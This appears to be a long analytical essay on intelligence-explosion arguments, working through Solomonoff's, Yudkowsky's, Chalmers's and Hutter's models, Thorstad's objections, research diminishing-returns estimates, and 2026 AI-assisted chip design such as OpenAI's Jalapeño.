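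If the doubling time is four years, the time Solomonoff gives for costs to halve, Yudkowsky's equation reaches infinity after 5.8 years. The equation has no term for spending because it treats everyone as moving to the newest chips immediately and for free. Someone would have to make and pay for those chips, and Solomonoff's first equation at least includes that step.

Yudkowsky did not expect infinite computation in finite time unless physical law is different in character from anything now known. He was more interested in what happens when chip progress stalls. Suppose that with human engineers, chips would stop improving in 2020 and start again only after a breakthrough in 2030. The uploads would need the same ten years of work to find it. But if they had started at human speed in 2008, they would have gone through eight doublings before the stall and would be running 256 times as fast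 as people, so those ten years of work would take two weeks of calendar time.

A temporary stall therefore barely changes the date of the infinity, but if the stall is permanent, speed stays finite. The stall shrinks to two weeks only if everything the breakthrough needs has also sped up. Yudkowsky allowed for this, writing that if hands and sensors were the slowest part, the equation should use their rate of improvement instead of the chips' rate.

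### Using faster computers and running on them

Some readers of the blog thought that Moore's law already worked this way, since chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky answered with a parable about a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. A friend recommends compound interest, so the man buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, but he spends the $500 too. Money is now producing money, but his income has only risen to $100,500 a year. If he had $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his holdings would grow exponentially, by 4% a year.

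One can tell the two situations apart by giving the man an unexpected $10,000 and watching his income. The windfall changes nothing in the long run if he always buys the same small amount of bonds, but it raises his income if he invests half of whatever he receives.

Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Intel's engineers in 2008 received computers from 2018, sealed so that nobody could copy the technology. He guessed that Moore's law would speed up from a doubling every 18 months to perhaps one every 17, and that with computers from 1998 it might slow to one every 19. He did not think computing power was what held the engineers back.

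Engineers who run on the chips would respond very differently. If they received chips six doublings ahead of their own, they would then think 2⁶ = 64 times as fast, and with the same knowledge, their next doubling would take eight or nine days instead of 18 months. They might not notice any change in themselves, but they would see the planets move more slowly across the sky.

A commenter called Jed disputed the guess about Intel. He had worked there, including two years in the area that develops manufacturing processes, and thought progress was probably close to proportional to computing power. A chip's speed depends on its slowest signal paths, which engineers find and fix by simulating the physics. Better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. Intel also couldn't simply replace a fast computer with many old ones, because software that runs well on many processors at once is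 hard to write and harder to change. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not known how heavily chip design relied on such simulations.

When Yudkowsky asked for numbers, Jed estimated that computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. But he conservatively assumed that they would not speed up the development of manufacturing processes, which requires a lot of physical experimentation. The manufacturing process determines how many transistors fit on a chip, so Intel could have produced hundreds of times as many designs, or much more adventurous ones, but could not have fit more transistors on each chip.

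The two estimates differ less than they seem to, because Jed's applies to design and Yudkowsky's to Moore's law as a whole. Jed also said that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips had become hundreds of times more complex. Engineers had used the extra computing power to handle the extra complexity. This supports Jed's claim that they needed that power, and explains why better computers had not made Moore's law accelerate.

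### What recursion adds to a growth curve

Hanson replied in the comments that Yudkowsky was using "recursion" in two ways. One meaning was accelerating growth, in which case nobody knows which real systems are recursive until they have seen whether growth accelerates. The other was a loop in which each factor helps the next one grow, but many such loops do not accelerate. Hanson added that the model was "extremely stark" and left out items that even the simplest standard growth models include.

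Yudkowsky replied that he meant neither. To add recursion to a growth curve, one takes the function that describes progress over time, y = F(t), and uses it to describe the rate of progress instead, dy/dt = F(y). The result depends on the starting curve, as the following cases show for chip speed.

| Chip speed when researchers think at a constant pace | Chip speed when the researchers run on the chips | Infinite at a definite date? |
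|---|---|---|
| Rises with the square root of time | Rises in proportion to time | No |
| Rises in proportion to time | Rises exponentially | No |
| Rises with the square of time | Rises as 1/(C − t)² | Yes |
| Rises exponentially | Rises as 1/(C − t) | Yes |

An infinite result therefore does not require Moore's law to be exponential, since progress that grows with the square of time is enough. But running researchers on their own chips does not guarantee an infinite result. Yudkowsky told Hanson that most self-improving systems would fail to take off, and that one whose output stayed flat could be stuck "for a billion years". He overstated the case when he added that, with weak returns, the recursive version would be slower than the original, because that can happen only if the researchers start out slower than people. Researchers who run at human speed or faster from the start will, by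 any date, have done at least as much work as people would have.

Hanson objected that even if the operation was clear, it was an open question which AI systems would have this property. He also asked why Yudkowsky had described Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, as "not recursive enough", since a system either has the extra feedback or lacks it. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's inventions had made him a better engineer, but not by enough to produce further inventions of the same kind. He added that Engelbart "wasn't running on his own chips". Hanson then asked where the line lay between a tremendous effect and a fractional one.

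In a model with only one growing quantity, the strength of the feedback is a number, so no dividing line is needed. Over ten years, a doubling every 18 months makes chips about 100 times as fast. If chips that much faster shorten the doubling time from 18 months to 17, as Yudkowsky guessed, the pace of research rises by about 6%. The pace is then proportional to chip speed to the power 0.012, and the exponent r in the growth equation is 1.012. If the engineers run on the chips, the pace is proportional to chip speed itself, and r is 2. If these relations held at every speed, chip speed would become infinite after about 175 years in the first case and 26 months in the second.

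Hanson doubted that anyone could extend such a definition to more realistic models, which is a better objection than his complaint about the word. Intel depends on simulation, skilled people, physical experiments and very expensive factories, and one number cannot describe how it would respond to an improvement in only one of them. Yudkowsky avoided the problem by assuming that the whole economy speeds up together. The thought experiment therefore shows how strong the feedback would be under that assumption, but it is of little use for predicting what would happen if some parts of the economy stayed slow.

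### AI in chip design in 2026

AI systems now do some of the work that Yudkowsky gave to uploads. In June 2026 OpenAI presented Jalapeño, its first chip, developed with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI (2026), in *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil LLM-optimized inference chip*, stated that the chip took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, the point at which the designers hand the finished layout to the manufacturer. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reported that this was half the typical development time.

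It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from AI. OpenAI credited its models with speeding up "parts of the design and optimization process", but it also credited Broadcom's expertise and close work between its own software and hardware engineers. In *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, Shilov (2026) complained that the companies had disclosed few details. Even if AI deserved all the credit, it would only have made the design stage twice as fast.

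OpenAI has since given more specific results. In August it reported that, for selected parts of some language models, code written by AI ran on Jalapeño 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. OpenAI noted that these figures don't apply to a whole model. An improvement of that size across all computing would equal two to three and a half years of progress at Solomonoff's four-year rate. In November OpenAI reported that its models had also improved circuits in Jalapeño itself, worked on hardware from the chip company AMD and designed a processor core from a specification.

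Other projects give AI agents nearly the whole design job. According to *Design Conductor* (2026), a new leading-edge chip usually costs well over $400 million and takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months. Its system of AI agents designed a simpler chip, a 1.5 GHz processor that can run Linux. The system had trouble reasoning about overall architecture and signal timing, and it needed very precise instructions. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes a successor that took a chip for running language models from concept to layout in 80 hours.

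These agents still depend on tools that people built. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026) tested commercial agents with high-level synthesis, in which the designer writes something like an ordinary program and software translates it into a circuit. The combination was particularly promising, which the paper attributes to both the AI models and the human knowledge built into the translation software.

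An agent that designs a chip in 80 hours is more like Yudkowsky's uploads than like a human engineer using a computer, because faster hardware speeds up the agent itself. On hardware twice as fast, it might finish in 40 hours, provided the design tools sped up as well. Jalapeño even completes a small version of this loop, because it is an inference chip, built to run finished models rather than train new ones, and can therefore run an artificial chip designer. Test samples were already running one of OpenAI's coding models in June. But a better designer would have to be trained, and Jalapeño is not meant for training. For that reason, Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) described OpenAI as still highly dependent on Nvidia and other suppliers.

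All of this progress is on the design side of the division Jed described in 2008. None of the reported systems makes a chip or develops a process for making smaller transistors. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces Jalapeño on its 3-nanometre process. Broadcom turned the design into silicon and supplied the networking, while the electronics company Celestica handles boards and racks. Each chip also needs 216 gigabytes of the newest high-bandwidth memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*.

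These stages take far longer than 80 hours. When OpenAI presented working samples in June, it planned the first deployment for the end of the year. A designer running twice as fast would have saved less than two days of that wait, and only if the design had still been unfinished.

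## Faster minds, more minds and better minds

Yudkowsky's uploads think faster than the engineers they replace, but no better. Solomonoff's machines become more numerous, and Good's become more intelligent. Step 3, the claim that faster computers speed up research in proportion, is true almost by definition for a mind that runs faster, provided that everything it works with runs faster too. The claim needs a separate argument if the minds become more numerous or more intelligent instead.

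### A chimpanzee with more time

A chimpanzee's brain has about a quarter of the volume of a human's, but *Sustained Strong Recursion* points out that a chimpanzee cannot do in four years what a human can do in one. Extra time does not make up for a worse mind, so extra speed does not either, because it only fits more thinking time into a year.

The comparison shows that brain volume multiplied by time is a bad measure of intellectual work. It also points to a problem with the speed-only version of the singularity. Faster researchers only reach the same results sooner, so speed alone won't get them to the next chip if it needs an idea they could never have had.

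But comparing humans with chimpanzees does not show how far a mind could improve on a human one. Part of the difference between the species may come from accumulated knowledge rather than individual brains. Humans can speak and write, so an engineer starts from what thousands of generations have learned, while a chimpanzee starts from very little.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) ranks the ways of using extra computing power, with more minds helping least, faster or larger minds helping more, and better-designed minds helping most. Yudkowsky puts speed above numbers because some steps need the results of earlier ones. One fast processor can do the work of ten slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but ten slow ones cannot always do the work of a fast one.

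Yudkowsky's evidence on the value of more minds includes a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people. About 5,000 of them voted on a typical move, and Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky concludes that human brains combine poorly, although he grants that the team played far better than its best members could have alone. He also admits in a footnote that Kasparov was reading the team's discussion forum during the game, which weakens the evidence a good deal.

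The game is an even poorer guide to copies of an AI, because the voters had to put every thought into words, whereas copies could pass on a skill or a half-finished analysis directly. In Solomonoff's equations, bad teamwork also only delays the infinite result and does not rule it out.

### From AI to AI++

Good's argument concerns better minds, and Chalmers reconstructed it in 2010 with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

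1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters".

For the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster.

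Whether the second premise holds depends on how people build the first AI. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Brain simulation has the same drawback, because making a copy more exact does not make it more intelligent. Programming and machine learning leave more room for improvement, and Chalmers expects one of these or a similar method to take over even if the first AI is a simulated brain.

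The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that people build an AI+ that is 10% more intelligent than they are. If the thesis holds, it can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 generations the newest system is more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who started the chain. Chalmers also gives an example of how the thesis might fail, in which a 10% gain leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case the systems never become more than about 21% more intelligent than those people, however long the chain continues.

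This argument includes no timescale. If each generation takes a year, a steady 10% gain is ordinary exponential growth. Chalmers gets "soon after" by adding that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the brain, which makes every generation short but does not make each one shorter than the last. The proportionality thesis supplies step 4, gains without limit, but an infinite result by a definite date also requires the time between generations to shrink.

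As evidence for the thesis, Chalmers offers the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who was not much better at design than an average person but designed a computer, while the average person designed "nothing of importance". The philosopher Thorstad (2024) replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability, because many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed a computer. It is also unclear whether Turing's machines could design anything.

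These objections seem right to me as far as the Turing example goes, but they leave the thesis unproven rather than false.

Chalmers does not need the thesis to hold forever either, since a few dozen generations would be enough to reach AI++. In 2012, replying to 26 commentaries on his article, he was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the thesis, because he thought the whole argument might depend on it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had objected that ever smaller gains approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions require every gain to exceed a fixed minimum. This answers the logical objection but leaves open whether such gains will keep coming.

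Some people doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. Chalmers therefore restates the argument for any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. It is then a separate question whether runaway growth in programming ability would also improve other abilities, such as doing science or making peace.

Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that stops systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones. He lists disasters, shortages of resources, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war might end the research, or energy or money might run out. People might decide against building AI+, governments might forbid it, or an AI+ might see no advantage in creating a successor. Chalmers considers disinclination and prevention the most likely defeaters. An upper limit on intelligence, or steeply diminishing returns, would not count as a defeater, because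 systems would then lack the ability to create more intelligent ones.

### Inside and outside a speed explosion

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Hutter (2012) considers what happens if minds only get faster. He imagines a society of simulated people on computers whose speed grows hyperbolically. If their whole world speeds up evenly, they cannot tell, because their clocks and surroundings keep pace with their thoughts. They would notice only if they could observe the outside universe, which would appear to slow down and eventually stop.

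People outside see a runaway process. At first they can record events and replay them in slow motion, though they fall further behind. Later their instruments are too slow, and they can measure only coarse physical properties such as heat. Hutter adds that an efficient society would compress its data, and that perfectly compressed data looks like random noise. Outsiders might therefore not recognise it as a sign of intelligence.

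The halving series shows how far the two calendars drift apart.

| Doublings completed | Years outside | Years inside | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 3.996 | 20 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 3.999996 | 40 | about 1 million |
| all of them | 4 | infinite | infinite |

Measured in inside time, speed doubles every two years forever, which is ordinary exponential growth. Nobody inside ever lives through an infinite moment or has an infinitely fast computer. The change is infinite only in the sense that an endless history inside, each part of it finite, fits into four years outside. This would still matter a great deal to the people outside, who at year four would face the results of unlimited work.

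Chalmers thinks the insiders would probably notice a change. Some processes would probably not speed up, so the insiders could compare their own speed with those, and better algorithms would change how they think as well as how fast. Slow processes could also disrupt the ordinary progress that Hutter describes. After the insiders' speed had doubled ten times, an experiment that takes a week outside would last almost 20 years for them.

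The line between speed and intelligence is not sharp. Hutter notes that a mind that speeds up while its surroundings do not can think longer about each observation, and so should make better decisions, up to the limit the information allows. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years, and thinks it would be at least as far above humans as humans are above dogs. Doing five years' thinking in a second would mean running about 160 million times as fast as a person. At Drexler's upper bound of a million times human speed, the same thinking would take about two and a half minutes. These figures leave out the time the real project needed to build reactors and factories. A speed explosion could therefore change the world enormously even if speeds stayed finite and the way minds work did not improve.

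### What a mind gains by improving itself

By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected faster chips to matter much. He remarked that humans did not come to dominate the planet by evolving the fastest neurons. He asked instead about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve that intelligence.

He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to less than one new neutron, and grows if it leads to more than one. In the Chicago reactor the figure was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew so slowly only because a small share of the neutrons appeared after a delay. With the same figure but no delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, so the time a generation takes can matter as much as the gain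 it brings.

A chain reaction with a constant generation time grows only exponentially, even in a bomb. Yudkowsky's argument concerns an enormous jump in intelligence, which does not have to be infinite.

His main evidence is human evolution. If each improvement in intelligence were much harder than the last, the later stages should have taken far longer. But the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from there to modern humans took about 1.8 million. Brains also grew as they became more efficient. If extra thinking had brought little further benefit, greater efficiency should have led to smaller brains, because the brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy.

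Yudkowsky backs this up with a calculation from genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% has about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and spreading through a population of half a million takes about 875 generations. If the advantage were ten times smaller, the mutation would take ten times as long and have a tenth of the chance. Sharply falling returns would therefore have almost stopped the evolution of intelligence.

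The argument has several weak points, most of which Yudkowsky raises himself. Fossils record skull sizes and tools, not intelligence. Natural selection may have come to favour intelligence more strongly over time, which could hide diminishing returns. Small differences in intelligence may also have brought outsized rewards, for instance if everyone wanted the cleverest mate. And language may have been a gain that a species can make only once. Yudkowsky replies that a species as young as ours is unlikely to have crossed every important threshold already, which is plausible but hard to test.

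Suppose, though, that he is right, and that steady effort by evolution produced steady gains. If a mind's own intelligence now supplies the effort, intelligence grows in proportion to itself, and so exponentially. It would reach infinity by a definite date only if steady effort produced accelerating gains. Brain size did grow somewhat faster than linearly, but Yudkowsky thinks stronger selection could explain that.

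His second kind of evidence is about software and comes from chess. A modern chess program on a ten-year-old computer plays better than a ten-year-old program on a modern computer. By 2013 a program using 2.8 billion operations a second, a tiny fraction of his estimate for the brain, played far better than Kasparov. But people wrote those programs, and a program that plays better chess is no better at writing chess programs. The evidence supports the possibility of better minds, but it doesn't show that each would build the next.

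### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad disputes the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. That increase would be large but finite, so his objections are not only to literally infinite growth. Chalmers, Hutter and Yudkowsky had already answered versions of them.

**The burden of proof.** Long periods of accelerating growth are unusual, and Thorstad argues that a few suggestive considerations are not enough to make one likely. Yudkowsky answers that old trends are a poor guide once their causes change. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who noted that a past link between inflation and unemployment shifted when policymakers tried to exploit it. Moore's law describes what human engineers achieved at human speed, and we have little reason to expect the same curve from machine engineers.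 Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason to distrust a forecast of unchanged growth, but it isn't evidence for any particular acceleration. A claim of infinite change also needs much stronger support than a claim of a thousandfold gain, because it requires the acceleration to continue at every level.

**Good ideas become harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest ideas are found first, whoever is looking, so replacing people with machines does not help. Economists have measured the effect in several fields. Chalmers replies that more intelligent systems would find new methods, and could move straight to a promising kind of design instead of gradually improving the old one. Yudkowsky would point to evolution, but his view is harder to square with his own judgement that science has advanced at a roughly constant rate for decades while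 the number of scientists has risen sharply. He mostly blames human institutions for this, though he allows that the problems may have become harder, as Thorstad would expect.

This objection weakens the case for infinite growth much more than the case for a large jump. At the pace used in the table of growth curves, a thousandfold increase takes just under 4 years with an exponent of 2, 28 years with an exponent of 1, and 245 years with an exponent of 1/2. Only the first curve ever becomes infinite, but a thousandfold increase in 28 years is still very fast.

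Thorstad uses the same evidence against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* includes a model in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. Bostrom assumed that a constant research effort had been doubling the capacity of machines every 18 months. If so, growth becomes hyperbolic when machines supply the effort themselves, as in Yudkowsky's equation for uploads. But Thorstad points out that the effort behind Moore's law had risen greatly, so the inference fails.

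If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes only ten times as fast. Mines, factories and power stations could all be bottlenecks. Yudkowsky answers that a sensible researcher works on whatever is holding it back. He adds that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that they are limited more by people than by instruments. He expects an AI to prefer improving its software, which requires no new factory, but concedes that better instruments might still take a long time to build.

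Thorstad goes too far when he writes that a single bottleneck could "halt" an intelligence explosion, since his own example allows a tenfold gain. A bottleneck that never improves rules out an infinite gain, but the limit it puts on a finite gain depends on its share of the work. A share of one tenth allows a gain of up to 10 times, and a share of one thousandth up to 1,000 times.

Transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Hutter and Chalmers both accept that the laws of physics probably forbid a literal infinity, but they reply that human brains and present computers are so far from the limits set by those laws that there is room for a vast increase first. This answers the objection about the laws of physics but not the one about heat and cost, which can slow growth long before any fundamental limit does.

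**More computing power adds little intelligence.** The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, where exponentially growing computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. This depends partly on how performance is measured, since a linear rise in chess rating means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Yudkowsky makes a more substantial objection: human brains are only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so whatever made the difference in intelligence did not take exponentially more hardware.

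The objection applies to better minds, not to faster ones. A computer that is twice as fast may be barely more intelligent, but it runs the same artificial researcher in half the time. If machines can do the research at all, the objection does not rule out the speed explosion, although the difficulty of the next idea or the slowness of everything outside the computer could still stop it.

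## Diminishing returns and bottlenecks in research

Step 4 is the assumption that every round of research brings a further gain, without limit. An infinite result needs more than that. Suppose that computers start at speed 1 and that each round adds one unit of speed. The gains then exceed every finite total. If the first round takes a year, the second takes half a year, because the researchers now run twice as fast, the third takes a third of a year, and so on. The waiting times shrink towards zero, but their sum still grows past every number:

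1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … = ∞

The first 12,367 rounds take ten years, and by then the computers are more than 12,000 times as fast as at the start. This growth is roughly exponential, so the speed never becomes infinite. To reach infinite speed in finite time, the gains must continue forever and be large enough, so the argument depends on how quickly research gets harder.

### The ideas equation

Economists usually write the growth of ideas as

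(dA/dt)/A = θSA^(−β).

A is the level of technology, S is the amount of research done per year, and θ is a constant. The left side is the percentage growth rate. The exponent β measures diminishing returns. If β = 0, a fixed number of researchers produces the same percentage gain every year. If β is positive, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as much research as the one before, so if β = 1, the required research doubles each time.

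Now let machines do the research on the computers they improve. S is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = kA^(2−β).

This is the earlier growth equation with an exponent of 2 − β. It gives the halving series if β = 0 and a finite-time singularity for any β below 1. At β = 1, the extra research exactly offsets the extra difficulty, and growth is exponential. At β = 2, A rises by the same amount every year, even though machines do all the research and keep getting faster.

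### How much harder research has become

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimated β by comparing how fast research effort had to grow with how fast technology improved. Its best-known result is that doubling the density of a computer chip took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Chips improved by about 35% a year over that period, while the research needed for a given percentage gain rose by only about 7% a year. Dividing 7 by 35 gives a β of 0.2, far below 1, although people often cite the 18-fold increase as evidence against a singularity.

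For the US economy as a whole, the research needed for a given percentage gain in productivity rose by about 5% a year, slightly slower than for chips. But productivity grew by only about 1.6% a year, far more slowly than chips improved, so β is about 3.1.

The evidence on software is thinner. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses a value near 1, taken from work on chess engines by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also arrives at 1 for AI software, by dividing two growth rates. It estimates that each year research effort has roughly tripled and the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen to a third.

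The yearly gain in efficiency is uncertain, with listed estimates ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold. With research effort tripling each year, the lowest estimate would mean a β of about 2.7 and the highest about 0.5. Software may therefore fall on either side of the threshold for infinite growth in finite time.

### Solomonoff's equations with diminishing returns

Solomonoff assumed in 1985 that a community of a given size always cuts computing costs by the same percentage, which amounts to setting β at zero. His first equation, dc/dt = Rx, can stay as it is. Here c is the size of the community, x is computing power per dollar, and R is the spending on artificial researchers. The second equation becomes

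d(ln x)/dt = Acx^(−β),

where A is again Solomonoff's constant rather than the level of technology. Multiplying by x gives dx/dt = Acx^(1−β). Dividing the first equation by this one removes time:

c dc = (R/A)x^β dx.

Integrating from c = x = 1 gives

(c² − 1)/2 = (R/A)(x^(1+β) − 1)/(1 + β).

Once both quantities are large, x is therefore proportional to c^(2/(1+β)). The community grows at the rate Rx, so

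dc/dt ≈ constant × c^(2/(1+β)).

The exponent exceeds 1 only if 2 > 1 + β, that is, if β < 1. The finite-time singularity occurs at every such value of β, but not at β = 1.

The table uses Solomonoff's example with R = 0.1.

| β | Exponent of c | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Solomonoff) | 2 | infinite after 11 years |
| 0.2 (chips) | 1.67 | infinite after 14.6 years |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | infinite after about 147 years |
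| 1 (roughly software) | 1 | 12 times the original community after 20 years, about 635 times after 50 |
| 3.1 (whole economy) | 0.49 | 5 times the original community after 20 years, 18 times after 50 |

Diminishing returns at the rate seen in the history of chips would delay Solomonoff's infinity point by less than four years. If computing instead became as hard to improve as the economy in general, the research community would grow roughly with the square of time, and computing power per dollar would grow slightly slower than linearly.

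Duplicated work makes the condition for reaching infinity stricter. If the community's output rises only as c^λ, with λ below 1, the same steps show that β must be below λ. In Solomonoff's original equations, duplication could only delay the infinity, but combined with diminishing returns it can prevent the infinity, for example when β is 0.6 and λ is 0.5.

None of this shows whether β stays constant. The chip estimate covers about four decades of human research, but an infinite result requires β to stay below 1 at every level of technology ever reached.

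### Software on fixed hardware

New chip factories take years to build, so the fastest feedback loop would involve only software. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether progress in this loop could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of hardware. More efficient software lets the same computers run more copies of an artificial researcher, so each improvement adds to the workforce.

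They illustrate this with one artificial researcher who writes a paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the hardware can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress fizzles out. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and the software's efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. In the ideas equation, β is about 1.6 in the first case and about 0.6 in the second.

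Eth and Davidson consider how many times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles, and call this number the returns to research. If no work is duplicated, it equals 1/β, so progress keeps accelerating when the returns are above 1.

Most of the estimates come from the research group Epoch AI, which compared efficiency gains with the growing number of researchers in each field. The central estimate of the returns for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for planning under constraints) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The estimate is 1.6 for the amount of data a program needs to learn by trial and error.

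Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures. Some improvements, such as methods that let a model think faster, multiply the effect of better training and might raise the returns by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, might double the returns again. Their best guess is then 1 to 4. But researchers made all these gains while their computing power was growing, so for fixed hardware Eth and Davidson lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2.

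The corrections are judgements, not measurements, and they are large enough to move most of the raw estimates across the threshold. The raw data have problems too. A count of researchers doesn't measure how good they are or how much equipment they use. The image-recognition figure measures how much computing it took to train a system, whereas the toy model depends on how much it takes to run one. Hardware growth may also have made the historical returns look better than they were, because each new scale of computing brought easy discoveries that would not be available on fixed hardware.

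Progress is fast at first even in the unfavourable half of the range. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes one month. With returns of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times better within ten months. With returns of 3, the first three doublings take 30, 19 and 12 days, and the infinite series of doublings would finish in under three months. Eth and Davidson do not expect the series to finish, because returns must fall to zero when software reaches the limit of what fixed hardware can do. They argue that the first systems that can automate the work need not be close to this limit.

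### Several loops at once

Hardware would not stay fixed, because machines could help improve chips and a richer economy could buy more of them. Davidson and colleagues model two feedback loops. One runs through a network of research sectors, where progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. The other runs through the economy, where higher output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

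The condition can be worked out by hand in a simplified version with three kinds of technology: software, chips and everything else. Suppose that machines do a share f of the research tasks in a field, and that 1% more effective computing power raises the field's research effort by f%. In the long run, research effort has to grow β times as fast as technology, so the same 1% raises technology by f/β%. Effective computing power is the efficiency of software times the quality of chips times the number of chips. If a 1% increase in effective computing power leads to a further increase of more than 1%, growth keeps accelerating.

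For hardware research alone, β is 0.2, so the strength of the loop is f/0.2, or 5f, which reaches 1 when machines do 20% of the tasks. Adding software, with a β of 1, raises the strength to 5f + f = 6f, which reaches 1 when machines do one sixth of the tasks, or about 17%. Software alone has a strength of f, which reaches but does not exceed 1 even with complete automation.

If machines do the same share of tasks everywhere, including the production of goods, the total gains two more terms. Automated production adds f, because more computing power means more output and therefore more chips. General technology adds f/3.1, or about 0.32f. This second term rises by half, to about 0.48f, if capital earns a third of all income, because a richer economy also accumulates more ordinary capital. The total is then about 7.5f, so the threshold is 13%.

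These thresholds are surprisingly low because chips supply 5 of the 7.5 units. If chips became as hard to improve as software, with a β of 1 instead of 0.2, the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13% to 29%.

In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to recent trends in AI, machines do all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. In the simple condition, software contributes 1, chips 0.25 and the rest of the economy about 0.07, for a total of 1.32. Software alone would only reach the threshold of 1, so a little automation elsewhere is enough to exceed it.

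### Left shoes and right shoes

So far, a shortage of one input has only weakened the loop. If machines do 20% of the tasks, making them a million times more productive raises research effort by a factor of about 16. A further millionfold gain raises it by the same factor again, and there is no ceiling. Whether real research works like this depends on how easily one input can replace another.

Left and right shoes are the standard example of inputs that cannot replace each other. A shop with a hundred right shoes can sell at most a hundred pairs, however many left shoes it has. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero for shoes. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input caps output however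 abundant the other becomes. The calculations for the network of sectors used an elasticity of exactly 1.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the same assumption in an influential example from 2019. In their version, machines do a share a of the tasks in producing goods and a share b of the tasks in research. A 1% improvement in ideas raises output by e%. Better ideas raise output, higher output pays for more machines, and the machines help to find more ideas. Growth becomes infinite in finite time if

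eb > (1 − a)β.

The economist Philip Trammell found and repaired an error in the published proof. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) presents a shorter proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model. This proof replaces capital and ideas with powers of themselves, chosen so that diminishing returns drop out of each equation. The two resulting quantities drive each other's growth, and they reach infinity in finite time exactly when the condition holds. Wear on machines does not change the threshold, because the losses grow only in proportion to the stock of machines.

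With the whole-economy β of 3.1, e = 1 and the same share of automation in goods and research, the threshold is 76% of all tasks, compared with 13% in the simple network calculation. Most of the gap arises because computers in the network get better as well as more numerous, whereas machines in the older example only become more numerous, and chips have improved with unusually little extra effort.

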